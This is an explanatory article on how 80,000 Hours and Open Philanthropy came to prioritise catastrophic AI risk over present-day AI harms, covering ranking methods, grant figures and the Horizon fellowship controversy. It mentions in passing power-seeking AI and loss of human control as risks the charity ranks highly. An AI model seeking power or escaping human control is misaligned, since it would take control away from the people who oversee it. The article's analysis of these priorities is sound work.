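# How effective altruist funders and career advisers prioritized AI risk over other AI harms

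## How 80,000 Hours came to rank AI catastrophe first

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. 80,000 Hours, a British charity named after the rough number of hours in a working life, advises people on which careers would help others most. It also publishes a ranked list of the world's most pressing problems, with a longer article on each called a problem profile.

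80,000 Hours has ranked AI catastrophe at or near the top of its list since 2016. The term covers human extinction, permanent loss of control and comparable disasters from advanced AI. Present-day AI harms are those caused by systems already in use, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy, misinformation and copyright infringement.

80,000 Hours emphasizes catastrophe in large part because of longtermism, the view that effects on future generations should weigh heavily in what we do now. Benjamin Todd, who founded the charity with the philosopher William MacAskill, illustrates the view in 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* by comparing a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilization recovers, with one that kills everyone. The second war is about 1% worse if only people now alive count, but vastly worse if everyone who would have lived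 later counts too. If future people count, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is very valuable.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

80,000 Hours ranks problems by how much good one more person could do by working on them, which is a different thing from how bad they are. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that has also been the charity's largest funder, first devised the method. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines three factors:

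- Scale is the good that would follow from solving the whole problem.
- Tractability, which the charity calls solvability, is the share of the problem that would disappear if the resources devoted to it doubled.
- Neglectedness is the proportional increase in resources that one more person brings. A tenth colleague adds far more than a ten-thousandth.

*Against neglectedness*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, writes the factors out as fractions, which shows why they multiply:

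(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ increase in resources) × (increase in resources ÷ extra person) = good done ÷ extra person

The middle terms cancel when the factors are multiplied. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two extra points mean a tenfold increase, then adds the scores. It is reasonably confident in a ranking when the totals differ by at least four points, or a hundredfold, and treats smaller differences as close.

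Longtermism affects the ranking through the score for scale. On the charity's scoring table, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point scores 14 points, the same as saving a billion years of healthy life every year. 80,000 Hours calls such exchange rates extremely uncertain and acknowledges that they rest on judgments it does not fully explain.

The table below applies the method to AI catastrophe and to biased hiring software. Most of the inputs are invented for illustration, but the 10% risk is Benjamin Hilton's estimate from the charity's 2022 profile of AI risk.

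| Illustrative input | AI catastrophe | Biased hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Scale: healthy years lost over a century | 32 billion (a 10% chance that 8 billion people lose 40 years each) | 10 million (1 million applicants a year lose a tenth of a healthy year each) |
| Tractability: share solved by doubling the workforce | 1% | 10% |
| Neglectedness: people already at work | 1,000, so one more adds 0.1% | 1,000, so one more adds 0.1% |
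| Result: healthy years saved by one more person | 320,000 | 1,000 |

AI catastrophe comes out 320 times ahead because of its scale, even though the hiring problem is ten times easier to solve and the calculation counts no future people. The scale figure is a death toll multiplied by a probability that nobody has measured. Hilton noted that some experts put that probability as low as 0.5%, which would shrink the lead to sixteenfold. If doubling the workforce also removed only 0.01% of the risk, the bottom row of the charity's own tractability table, one more person working on AI catastrophe would save 160 healthy years. That is a sixth of the figure for hiring software, so people who fully accept the method can still disagree about the ranking.

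80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score higher than broad ones, as malaria does compared with global health. A campaign against one widely used hiring product could therefore score well even if "AI bias" as a whole does not.

### From global health to advanced AI

According to Todd's account for 80,000 Hours, he and his colleagues started with global poverty. In 2009 they were struck by its scale and by evidence that the best health programs in poor countries could do about 100 times as much good as typical social programs in rich ones. They then asked whether some other problem might be even larger and attract even less effort. They considered factory farming, then future generations, and then existential risks, meaning events that would permanently destroy humanity's potential. They first wrote about AI as an existential risk in 2013. In their first published list,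 in 2014, they ranked global catastrophic risks, including AI and biological threats, third.

80,000 Hours began ranking AI risk first in 2016, the year a Google DeepMind program beat a leading human player at Go, years earlier than many had expected. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the charity at the time rated AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world, its lowest-rated area.

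80,000 Hours' own pages differ on what has ranked first since then. *Our list of the most pressing world problems* puts AI and catastrophic pandemics jointly at the top "since 2016", while *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a profile from July 2025, puts AI there alone. The Effective Altruism Concepts summary also rates AI highest, and the only other areas in the "recommended" group are promoting effective altruism and research on priorities. Todd now describes loss of control of AI, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics as "nearly tied".

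Hilton argued the case at length in his August 2022 profile, putting the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 10% within 100 years. He estimated that about $50 million was spent on reducing the worst risks in 2020, compared with billions spent on making AI more capable. He also estimated that around 300 people worldwide worked directly on the problem, with a 90% range of about 100 to 1,500. When asked on the Forum why the number was so low, Hilton explained that he counted only work on existential safety and left out broader AI ethics, much of which he thought had little bearing on extinction.

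In April 2025, 80,000 Hours turned this ranking into a strategy. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* announced that the charity would put its active effort into the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can compete with people at nearly all intellectual work. The main reasons were that AGI by 2030 had become plausible and that laws and norms were not yet settled. Old articles on other causes would stay online and the job board would still list some jobs in them, but readers should not expect new articles on topics unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future.

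In June 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* added AI-enabled power grabs near the top, on the reasoning that a small group in control of advanced AI could seize power and keep it. It also removed "meta" problems, such as building effective altruism, and folded nuclear weapons into great power conflict. A month later, a new profile on power-seeking AI replaced Hilton's. Zershaaneh Qureshi, a writer for the charity, explained on the Forum that the older article had made a mostly theoretical case, while the new one drew on recent experiments.

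80,000 Hours has since softened its wording on timing. *80,000 Hours' List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026), a copy of the list published by Small Wars Journal in January 2026, stated that AGI might arrive "as soon as 2030". By March the list's introduction read "within the next decade", although the 2030 date remained further down the page.

### Which AI harms are on the list

As of November 2026, 80,000 Hours lists seven core problems. Two of them, loss of control and extreme power concentration, concern AI directly. The other five are climate change, global health, factory farming, engineered pandemics and conflict between great powers. A second group, called "emerging priorities", is mostly about AI and includes catastrophic misuse, the moral status of digital minds, "s-risks" (suffering on a vast scale) and gradual disempowerment, in which people cede control to AI step by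 step under competitive pressure.

Bias, privacy, misinformation, copyright and job loss have no entry in either group. They also have no heading in the charity's topic archive, where space governance has one with eight items. The archive's catch-all category, "other pressing problems", could include articles on them, but none has a profile on the menu. Some of these subjects appear inside other profiles in a different role, with surveillance and persuasion listed as tools a small group might use to entrench its rule. Todd treats job loss mainly as a matter for the reader's own career and refers people to a chapter on skills.

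In *How artificial intelligence could create the world's biggest problems*, Qureshi (2026) gives the charity's fullest answer to people who think present-day harms matter more. She lists chatbots that have encouraged teenagers to commit suicide, systems that pick up racist or sexist behavior from training data, the use of artists' work without permission or payment, and deepfake fraud. She calls these dangers "real and serious" and thinks lots of people should work on them, but she still puts catastrophe first. She argues that research into why models act as they do helps with both kinds of harm, so the choice between them is often less stark than it looks. She adds that future systems could threaten humanity's existence as well as individual people, and that each person has only one career.

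To show that AI risk is neglected, Qureshi compares its workforce with those of the Nature Conservancy, which employs 3,000 to 4,000 people, and the World Health Organization, which employs over 8,000. She gives no figure for people working on algorithmic bias, privacy or online fraud. Her comparison therefore supports the claim that AI catastrophe is neglected relative to climate change or public health, but not relative to the AI harms that the list omits.

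### How many people work on the risks

The charity's estimates for the AI catastrophe workforce vary by a factor of ten, largely because they count different things.

- About 1,000 is Todd's figure for alignment and control, the technical work of making AI act as intended and limiting the damage if it does not. He bases it on a 2025 count of roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff, so it takes in policy people as well. For concentration of power he puts the number in the tens.
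- "A few thousand" is Qureshi's estimate for everyone focused on the most important risks from AGI. She thinks the 2025 count is too low because it covers only organizations that openly brand themselves as working on AI safety.
- Fewer than 10,000 is the ceiling that 80,000 Hours gives on the list itself for people reducing the risks worldwide.

The 2025 count may also be too high. It comes from McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, and a researcher at one of the centers listed there commented that the center's 25 staff cover AI governance, ethics and the humanities very broadly. On the charity's scale, a tenfold difference in headcount changes a problem's score by two points. That is too little to overturn a thousandfold lead, but it could change the order of problems that Todd considers nearly tied.

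### What would change the order

80,000 Hours openly names four assumptions behind its ranking: AGI will probably transform the world and may come very soon; catastrophic risks deserve special attention because they are so large; all future generations matter; and a problem can be worth working on even when nobody is sure what helps. For someone who rejects all four, AI stands out less, and factory farming and global health move up. For someone who also gives no moral weight to animals, global health might come first. According to the June 2025 update, factory farming or global health may also be the better choice if AI progress stalls.

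Many of the judgments behind these assumptions come from a fairly close circle. 80,000 Hours draws mainly on researchers and advisers in effective altruism, AI and existential risk, and names Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) as one of them. The Forum post *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank* quotes the charity as saying it surveys experts and "generalist advisors who share our values". An outsider with different values might well give different numbers for scale.

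80,000 Hours holds that even without concern for future generations or animals, AI and biological risks would "plausibly still be our top issues", provided AGI is transformative and arrives as soon as 2030. If that is right, longtermism matters much less to the dispute. Todd's figures allow a rough test. If 10,000 people together cut the risk of everyone dying by one percentage point, that equals 80 million lives, or 8,000 for each of them. He estimates that this is perhaps 20 times what the same person could save by donating to global health over a career, which implies about 400 lives saved through donations.

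A reduction of a full percentage point is a lot to assume. Those 10,000 people would have to remove a tenth of the risk if the total is 10%, and the reduction is impossible if the total is below 1%. The next table repeats Todd's calculation with lower figures. The 3% and 0.38% come from a 2022 forecasting tournament that Qureshi describes, in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

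| Risk of catastrophe | Lives saved per person if 10,000 people remove a tenth of the risk | If they remove a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Hilton, 2022) | 8,000 | 800 |
| 3% (AI experts) | 2,400 | 240 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | about 300 | about 30 |

Three of the six results exceed the donor's 400 lives and three fall short, so "plausibly" is fair, though the claim depends on a risk of several percent and a workforce that can remove a good part of it. The tournament figures are old and cover only extinction, and Qureshi expects that both groups would give higher figures today. However, faster AI progress may not close the gap between the groups, because both already put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at around 90%, and the superforecasters' doubts were about how dangerous it would be.

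### An objection to the narrowing

80,000 Hours also posted its April 2025 strategy on the Forum, where it drew a long reply from a commenter whom the charity addressed as Rocky. Rocky found the new direction valuable but regretted the loss of the old organization, arguing that smaller projects could not soon replace a career service that covered many causes and had thirteen years of refinement and public trust behind it. Rocky also argued that the change could undermine its own purpose. If transformative AI is five years away, the world needs specialists in nuclear and biological risk to be at their best now, whether or not those specialists believe the forecasts, and people who would have found those careers through 80,000 Hours might no longer do so. Rocky wanted the AI work to have a separate name and the broad service to continue alongside it.

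The charity answered that it had considered building a second website and still might, but that it was now deciding what to do with its existing staff and site. The site did not convey how urgent the charity thought AI was. It would still cover nuclear and biological work where that helped the arrival of AGI go well. The charity accepted that it might lose part of its traditional audience, but weighed that against the risk of not telling readers what it really believed.

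This answers the point about resources better than the worry about the ranking. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI and that its views on them will probably become outdated. Each new edition of the list will therefore compare new research on AI with older research on other problems, which makes it harder for the charity to notice if another problem has overtaken AI. When a critic wrote that the charity was "effectively saying the analysis is done", Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours replied that organizations have always had to pick some intermediate goal on the way to doing good. Another commenter, untanglerfish, proposed that the charity commit in advance to resuming its broader work if AI investment fell below a stated sum or models missed a stated benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had already promised in its strategy post to identify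 warning signs of this kind, and had set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing course.

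## What Open Philanthropy paid for in AI governance, and why

Open Philanthropy reached much the same judgment about AI as 80,000 Hours and had far more money to act on it. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety work in 2015, when few other philanthropists were interested.

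In 2016, Open Philanthropy's staff put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. They defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Alexander Berger, now the chief executive, and Emily Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025) that the estimate felt very bold at the time. They add that they always thought good outcomes the most likely, and the program existed for the cases where things went badly.

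### Why doubt favored research over laws

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, explained his strategy in 2020 in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. He begins with a study that the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded in 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up, of what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons. The researchers briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who wrote a law that paid for dismantling more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser uses the law only as an example of how governing a technology can greatly reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, and does not claim that AI resembles loose nuclear weapons.

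Muehlhauser judged a grant by whether the work might improve outcomes from transformative AI, especially by making catastrophe less likely. Grantees did not have to share that motive. He expected much of the money to go to immediate, tractable questions whose answers had a decent chance of helping later. Research on auditing hiring software, for example, could qualify if the same methods might one day work on far more powerful systems, but making hiring fairer would not be enough by itself.

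Nobody knew which changes in law or industry practice would help. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might increase the risk by favoring developers in countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might ease political conflict by making everyone richer, or it might leave too little time for safety work. Muehlhauser calls this doubt about whether reaching a goal would help or hurt "sign uncertainty". It is separate from the usual doubt about whether anyone can reach the goal, and adds to it.

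A footnote to the essay shows the cost of sign uncertainty by comparing two imaginary grants of $1 million:

| | Chance of no effect | Chance of 100 units of harm | Chance of 100 units of benefit | Expected benefit | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant that cannot backfire | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| Grant that might backfire | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20 units | $50,000 |

Both grants have the same chance of success. The one that might backfire is twice as likely to do good as harm, but it costs twice as much as the other per unit of expected benefit. If its chance of harm rose to 40%, its expected benefit would be zero, however little it cost. Open Philanthropy practices what it calls hits-based giving, accepting many failures for a few very large successes. It can therefore tolerate many grants that achieve nothing, but far fewer that do harm.

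Specific laws did badly on this test, and regulation was Muehlhauser's first example of a goal that might do harm. He had no concrete list of goals because his expectations about their effects were still changing. Berger and Oehlsen confirm that this uncertainty led the funder to support academic research, set up institutions and train people, all of which would remain useful whichever policies turned out to be right. Muehlhauser was ready to promote only a few goals, including better methods for making sure that advanced AI systems can be trusted.

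Muehlhauser's essay for Open Philanthropy lists 37 grants that the funder made from 2015 to 2020 at least partly for their effect on AI governance. By his rough guess, 22 of them supported governance almost exclusively. Most of the 37 went to think tanks, universities and individual researchers, but the World Economic Forum and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also received grants.

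### The main grants

By far the largest grant on the list launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that studies technology and national security. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* reports a grant of $55 million over five years, awarded in January 2019. Staff expected demands for government action on AI to grow and thought the effects would depend on hard-to-foresee details, so they valued good advice highly. They also thought national security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and arms races.

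According to the same page, staff worried that heavy government involvement in AI, "and especially regulation", might be premature and harmful, and that CSET might hasten it by drawing attention to AI. They went ahead partly because they believed CSET shared their caution. So in 2019 Open Philanthropy was wary of AI regulation in general, including regulation that might have addressed catastrophe.

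Sources differ on the size of a later grant to CSET, in August 2021. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* both put it at $38.92 million over three years, while CSET announced an increase of $42 million. These are almost certainly the same grant, because CSET's news page describes the $42 million as the center's third round of funding, and the August 2021 award is the third on Open Philanthropy's list. Open Philanthropy's figure is the better one to use because it is more exact and comes from the funder. It brings the total for the three grants to $101.92 million, which fits CSET's statement that its funding for 2019 to 2025 exceeded $100 million.

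The table below lists these alongside the main grants to four other recipients. RAND is a large American research organization. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) does research and trains people for the field. The technology policy fellowship later became the Horizon fellowship, which places specialists in government offices and think tanks.

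| Recipient | Date | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.92 million | Good Ventures |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Good Ventures |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Good Ventures |
| RAND | April 2024 | $2.5 million | Good Ventures |
| RAND | July 2024 | $5 million | Open Philanthropy |
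| RAND | August 2024 | $6 million | Good Ventures |
| RAND | May 2025 | $2.5 million | Good Ventures |
| CNAS | July 2022 | $5.15 million | Good Ventures |
| GovAI | December 2021 | $2.54 million | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | May 2023 | $3 million | Good Ventures |
| GovAI | 2024 | $2.5 million | Good Ventures |
| GovAI | June 2025 | $2.8 million | Good Ventures |
| Technology policy fellowship, first cohort | January 2022 | $2.87 million | Good Ventures |

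These 15 grants total about $153 million, two-thirds of it for CSET. Several recipients also received other grants that are not counted here.

Much of the money went to organizations led by Jason Matheny, a former head of the American intelligence community's research agency. He was CSET's first leader, and Open Philanthropy's staff wrote in 2019 that they would have to reconsider their support if he left. He later became president of RAND, which received $32 million in the six gifts listed above for him to spend at his discretion. He divided it among a technology policy training program, a research fund, RAND's graduate school, a technology and security center and a new center for China studies, so not all of it went to AI.

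Letting a grantee's leader decide how to spend the money limits how far a funder can dictate conclusions, but a funder has less need to tell people what to study if it picks those who already share its concerns. Open Philanthropy chose Matheny partly for his outlook. Its staff considered him unusually attentive to the risks of new technology and thought he broadly shared their interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. Helen Toner, CSET's first director of strategy, had previously worked at Open Philanthropy.

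With the fellowship, Open Philanthropy again chose to fund people rather than policies. It supported 15 fellows in the first class, all working on AI or biosecurity in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. It was the first to fund the Horizon Institute for Public Service, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. Granted AI, a site that compiles foundations' tax filings, lists a further $11.8 million from Good Ventures to the institute in 2023.

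### Regulation of smaller harms

By 2025 the funder's leaders were more willing to name legislation they liked. Berger and Oehlsen count California's SB 53 and the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a bipartisan federal bill, as valuable policy work. Both proposals would require large AI developers to adopt certain safety and security practices. Berger and Oehlsen say governments can and should act now to reduce catastrophic risks.

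They are much less enthusiastic about other rules. They want regulation to be proportionate to the risk, and "often feel that proposed regulation targeting smaller-scale harms is overly restrictive". They are also typically skeptical of rules that they do not expect to reduce the worst risks. The doubts of 2020 had eased about laws aimed at catastrophe, but apparently not about other laws.

Berger and Oehlsen think that many of the proposed rules for smaller harms go too far. This is useful evidence for critics who think the funder's priorities work against people harmed by today's AI, because a funder could leave bias and privacy to others and still want their work to succeed. But Berger and Oehlsen don't name any law they consider too strict, so they could mean bias audits, copyright rules or something else. Their remark is also an opinion, and it doesn't show whether the funder ever paid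 anyone to oppose such a law.

Berger and Oehlsen stress that they fund people who disagree with them and with one another. One group they had supported found that AI language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens, while RAND, also a grantee, found that current models did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. The top prize in a contest for essays that might change Open Philanthropy's mind about AI risk went to a paper that strongly challenged its thinking.

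All of these disagreements are about how likely a catastrophe is or how one might happen. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance excluded governance work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI", although staff expected many strong applicants to hold views quite different from their own. A researcher who thought the risk exaggerated could apply, but not to study biased lending decisions for their own sake.

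A 2026 call for proposals was somewhat broader. Deena Mousa, a program officer on the global health side of Coefficient Giving, announced funding for work on how transformative AI might affect health and incomes. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* lists a budget of $10–30 million, an application deadline of August 21, and a particular focus on low- and middle-income countries. Eligible topics included helping those countries adapt when AI disrupts their labor markets, a harm that 80,000 Hours leaves off its list of problems. But the call was about preparing for a world transformed by AI, and its main examples did not include bias or privacy violations in existing products.

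The global health call's budget was small by the funder's standards. In a May 2026 recruitment post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving team leader estimated that one new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. That is more than the upper limit for the whole call.

### How much money, and how much for policy

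According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and by September 2026 was on track to commit over $1 billion that year. It committed $352 million in August alone, more than in all of 2025. One grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organization called Resolution, was larger than all 15 grants in the table above combined.

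In 2019 the funder still gave less each year to AI than to global health or scientific research. By 2025 AI made up about a third of the more than $1 billion it directed to all causes. The growth surprised even Berger. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published in March, he acknowledged that he had at first doubted whether the AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed. He also wrote that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026.

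The yearly totals cover "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", and biosecurity has its own figures. Coefficient Giving does not give a separate sum for policy, and it is unclear from the description whether the totals include policy grants. But its page for the fund that makes most of these grants, *Navigating Transformative AI*, lists governance and policy among the things the fund supports.

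Berger's letter reports that technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. If the yearly totals include policy and both sets of figures count grants in the same way, that leaves $122 million in 2024 and $194 million in 2025 for everything else. Those sums are a rough upper limit on policy grants, because they also covered security, training and recruitment. Much of the $1 billion for 2026 pays for researchers and computing power, so it is a poor measure of the funder's influence in Washington.

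Policy spending is likely to grow too. In July 2026 the funder put Caleb Watney in charge of U.S. AI policy. Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that the funder had supported early on. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) says that Muehlhauser helped recruit him and will concentrate on AI governance and international policy. *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, a job advertisement for Watney's team, says that new grantmakers are expected to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, and sometimes much more. They are also expected to build coalitions and find founders for new policy organizations, a more active role than the one Muehlhauser described in 2020.

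### Ties with 80,000 Hours

Muehlhauser's list includes Open Philanthropy grants to 80,000 Hours in 2018, 2019 and 2020, and he guessed that less than 35% of each supported AI governance. He also suspects that the charity's career guides, podcast episodes and job listings have improved the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI, though presumably only very slightly.

Money, ideas and people all move between the two organizations. As the previous section described, 80,000 Hours took its ranking method from Open Philanthropy and still consults the funder on its list. Coefficient Giving refers newcomers to 80,000 Hours' AI resources and recommends the charity's job board to anyone who wants to work for the organizations it funds. Someone can therefore read on 80,000 Hours that AI is the most pressing problem, use its board to find a job whose salary Coefficient Giving funds, and encounter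 the same view of AI at each step.

These ties make it hard to count the two organizations' agreement about AI as two separate pieces of evidence, but they do not show that Open Philanthropy's money led 80,000 Hours to rank AI first. 80,000 Hours first wrote about AI as an existential risk in 2013, two years before Open Philanthropy entered the field, and began ranking it first in 2016. The earliest grant to the charity on Muehlhauser's list came in 2018, although he lists only grants made at least partly for AI governance. The money may matter more in the future, since a charity has a financial reason to keep priorities that its largest funder shares.

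## The 2023 reporting on grant-funded staff in Washington

On October 13, 2023, Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics he interviewed feared that these fellows would shift Congress's attention to AI's long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain technology companies sooner.

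Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was then leading the Senate's work on how to regulate AI. His three main partners were Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), a summary of the article for Fortune, notes that each of the three had a fellow working on AI "or a closely related issue". Young's fellow worked on biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat on the Judiciary Committee who was involved in plans to license AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

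Bordelon also found fellows at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, that list included both current and former fellows. Other fellows worked at RAND and CSET, two think tanks that Open Philanthropy also funded.

### How a placement works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays the salaries of the fellows it places. Remco Zwetsloot, its co-founder, had the idea for the fellowship while recruiting for CSET. He kept meeting people who knew the technology well but had no policy experience, and found them risky to hire. A placement now has five steps:

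1. Donors give money to Horizon. For the first class, in 2022, Open Philanthropy instead made grants directly to the fellows and to some of their hosts.
2. Horizon selects fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test.
3. The fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, mostly online. They learn how the federal government works and how to write for policymakers.
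4. Fellows choose which offices to approach, and Horizon helps with introductions and interview preparation. The host decides whether to make an offer.
5. The fellow works full-time for the host, usually for one or two years. The host assigns and supervises the work, and Horizon pays for it.

Most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000 in 2023, and junior fellows earned $70,000. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he did not want low pay to keep people out but also did not want to attract people who would later refuse a government salary.

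Lazzaro explains that the legal basis is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies, so an office with a small budget can get a full-time specialist without paying the salary. Open Philanthropy was not the first donor to fund government staff. In December 2022, Politico had reported that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was helping to fund dozens of jobs in President Biden's administration.

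### Conflict of interest

Tim Stretton directs congressional oversight work at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group. He objected that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress to potentially write new laws", and called that a conflict of interest. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeats his criticism in an account of Horizon from late 2025. His objection did not depend on any fellow having done something wrong, because a conflict of interest exists when someone works on a matter in which the person paying them has a stake.

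Zwetsloot answered that Horizon takes no policy positions and had always had a "really hands-off relationship" with Open Philanthropy. He told the Chronicle that Horizon turns down donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes, and that the fellows and their hosts decide what to work on. His examples included auditing AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa and biotechnology research in Russia. One fellow in the first class had helped run the government's program of free COVID tests and masks. Zwetsloot also said that some fellows who had worked at AI companies were quite critical of what they had seen there.

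These safeguards would stop a donor from giving orders. As with CSET, though, a donor can also fund a program because it attracts people with similar concerns, and would then not need to give orders.

Stretton's argument has a weakness too, because he treated a foundation as though it were the AI industry. Open Philanthropy sold no AI products, so whether it shared the industry's interests depends on its ties to the companies that did, and it had quite a few in 2023.

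With OpenAI:

- Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to it in 2017.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had led a $50 million fundraising round for Asana, the software company that Dustin Moskovitz co-founded.
- Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and then CSET, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. So did Tasha McCauley, an adjunct researcher at RAND.
- Zwetsloot had worked there for a few months as a contractor.

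With Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021:

- Moskovitz was an early investor.
- Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on the board.
- Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.
- Matheny was one of five members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company.

The Anthropic ties matter more to Stretton's case. A grant to a nonprofit gives the donor no share of later profits, so the $30 million did not by itself let Open Philanthropy profit from OpenAI's success. But Moskovitz, as an investor in Anthropic, stood to gain from its success, and the official who recommended grants on AI policy helped govern Anthropic, which that policy would affect. A lawmaker would reasonably want to know both facts before accepting a fellow, though neither shows that anyone acted for Anthropic's benefit.

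### Disclosure and the question of beliefs

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman from Colorado who later helped lead the Office of Congressional Ethics, addressed disclosure. The title "Horizon fellow" does not reveal Open Philanthropy's funding, and people who meet a fellow in a senator's office may not know to ask about it.

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was a separate organization. He said its founders had first worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows themselves. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, he added that Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in choosing the fellows, training them or finding them hosts.

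Levine's answer is about control, but Skaggs had asked about disclosure, and a funder that exerts no control can still go undisclosed. The better defense is that Open Philanthropy had disclosed the funding on its own website, which gave the cost of the first class to the dollar and listed the 15 fellows by name, with their backgrounds and host organizations. Lazzaro's description of the funder as "covertly wielding influence" is therefore too strong, at least for the first class. But a page on a foundation's website does little to inform a voter, or a lobbyist meeting with a fellow, who has never heard of the foundation.

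The money has since become harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from the Vanguard Charitable Endowment Program in 2024. Both manage donor-advised funds, so the filings list them instead of the original donors. The Examiner reports that millions more came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which works in the same way. Horizon says it has many donors across the political spectrum, and according to the grant directory fundsforNGOs, it accepts no government or corporate money. An outsider can't fully check either statement against these filings, or tell how much Horizon still depends on Moskovitz and Tuna.

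Horizon also said that it did not screen applicants for their beliefs. Politico contrasted this with a recruitment document from 2022, when the program still belonged to Open Philanthropy. The funder's recruitment page for the first class invited people with an interest or expertise in "the long-term societal impacts of AI, biosecurity, and related emerging technologies". The announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, described the aim more openly as growing the community of people who work where American policy meets the funder's "longtermism-motivated work".

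In *Technology Policy Fellowship*, a question-and-answer thread on the Forum, the organizers listed three prompts from the application. One asked applicants for a policy idea they would like the government to pursue. Another asked how their interests and plans aligned with Open Philanthropy's goals on the effects of technology.

That is a question about beliefs, or close to one. An applicant could have answered it by discussing pandemics, without believing that AI was likely to kill everyone, but someone mainly concerned about biased hiring software would have found it awkward to answer. Horizon's statement may well be true of the independent institute. In its 2026 call for applicants, as Binghamton University published it, the institute sought expertise and did not mention long-term risk or a donor's goals. But the statement is a poor description of how the first class was selected, and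 some of the fellows in Bordelon's article may have come from that class.

### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, accused Open Philanthropy of promoting a licensing system that would protect companies in its network. Under such a system, developers would need government permission to build or release certain models. *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, an article in the conservative magazine The New American, quotes her as saying that only some companies could cope with licensing, which "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further".

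Levine told Politico that rules for the most advanced models would instead give an advantage to start-ups and independent researchers building less dangerous systems, because the rules would exempt them and impose costs on companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would favor today's leading companies.

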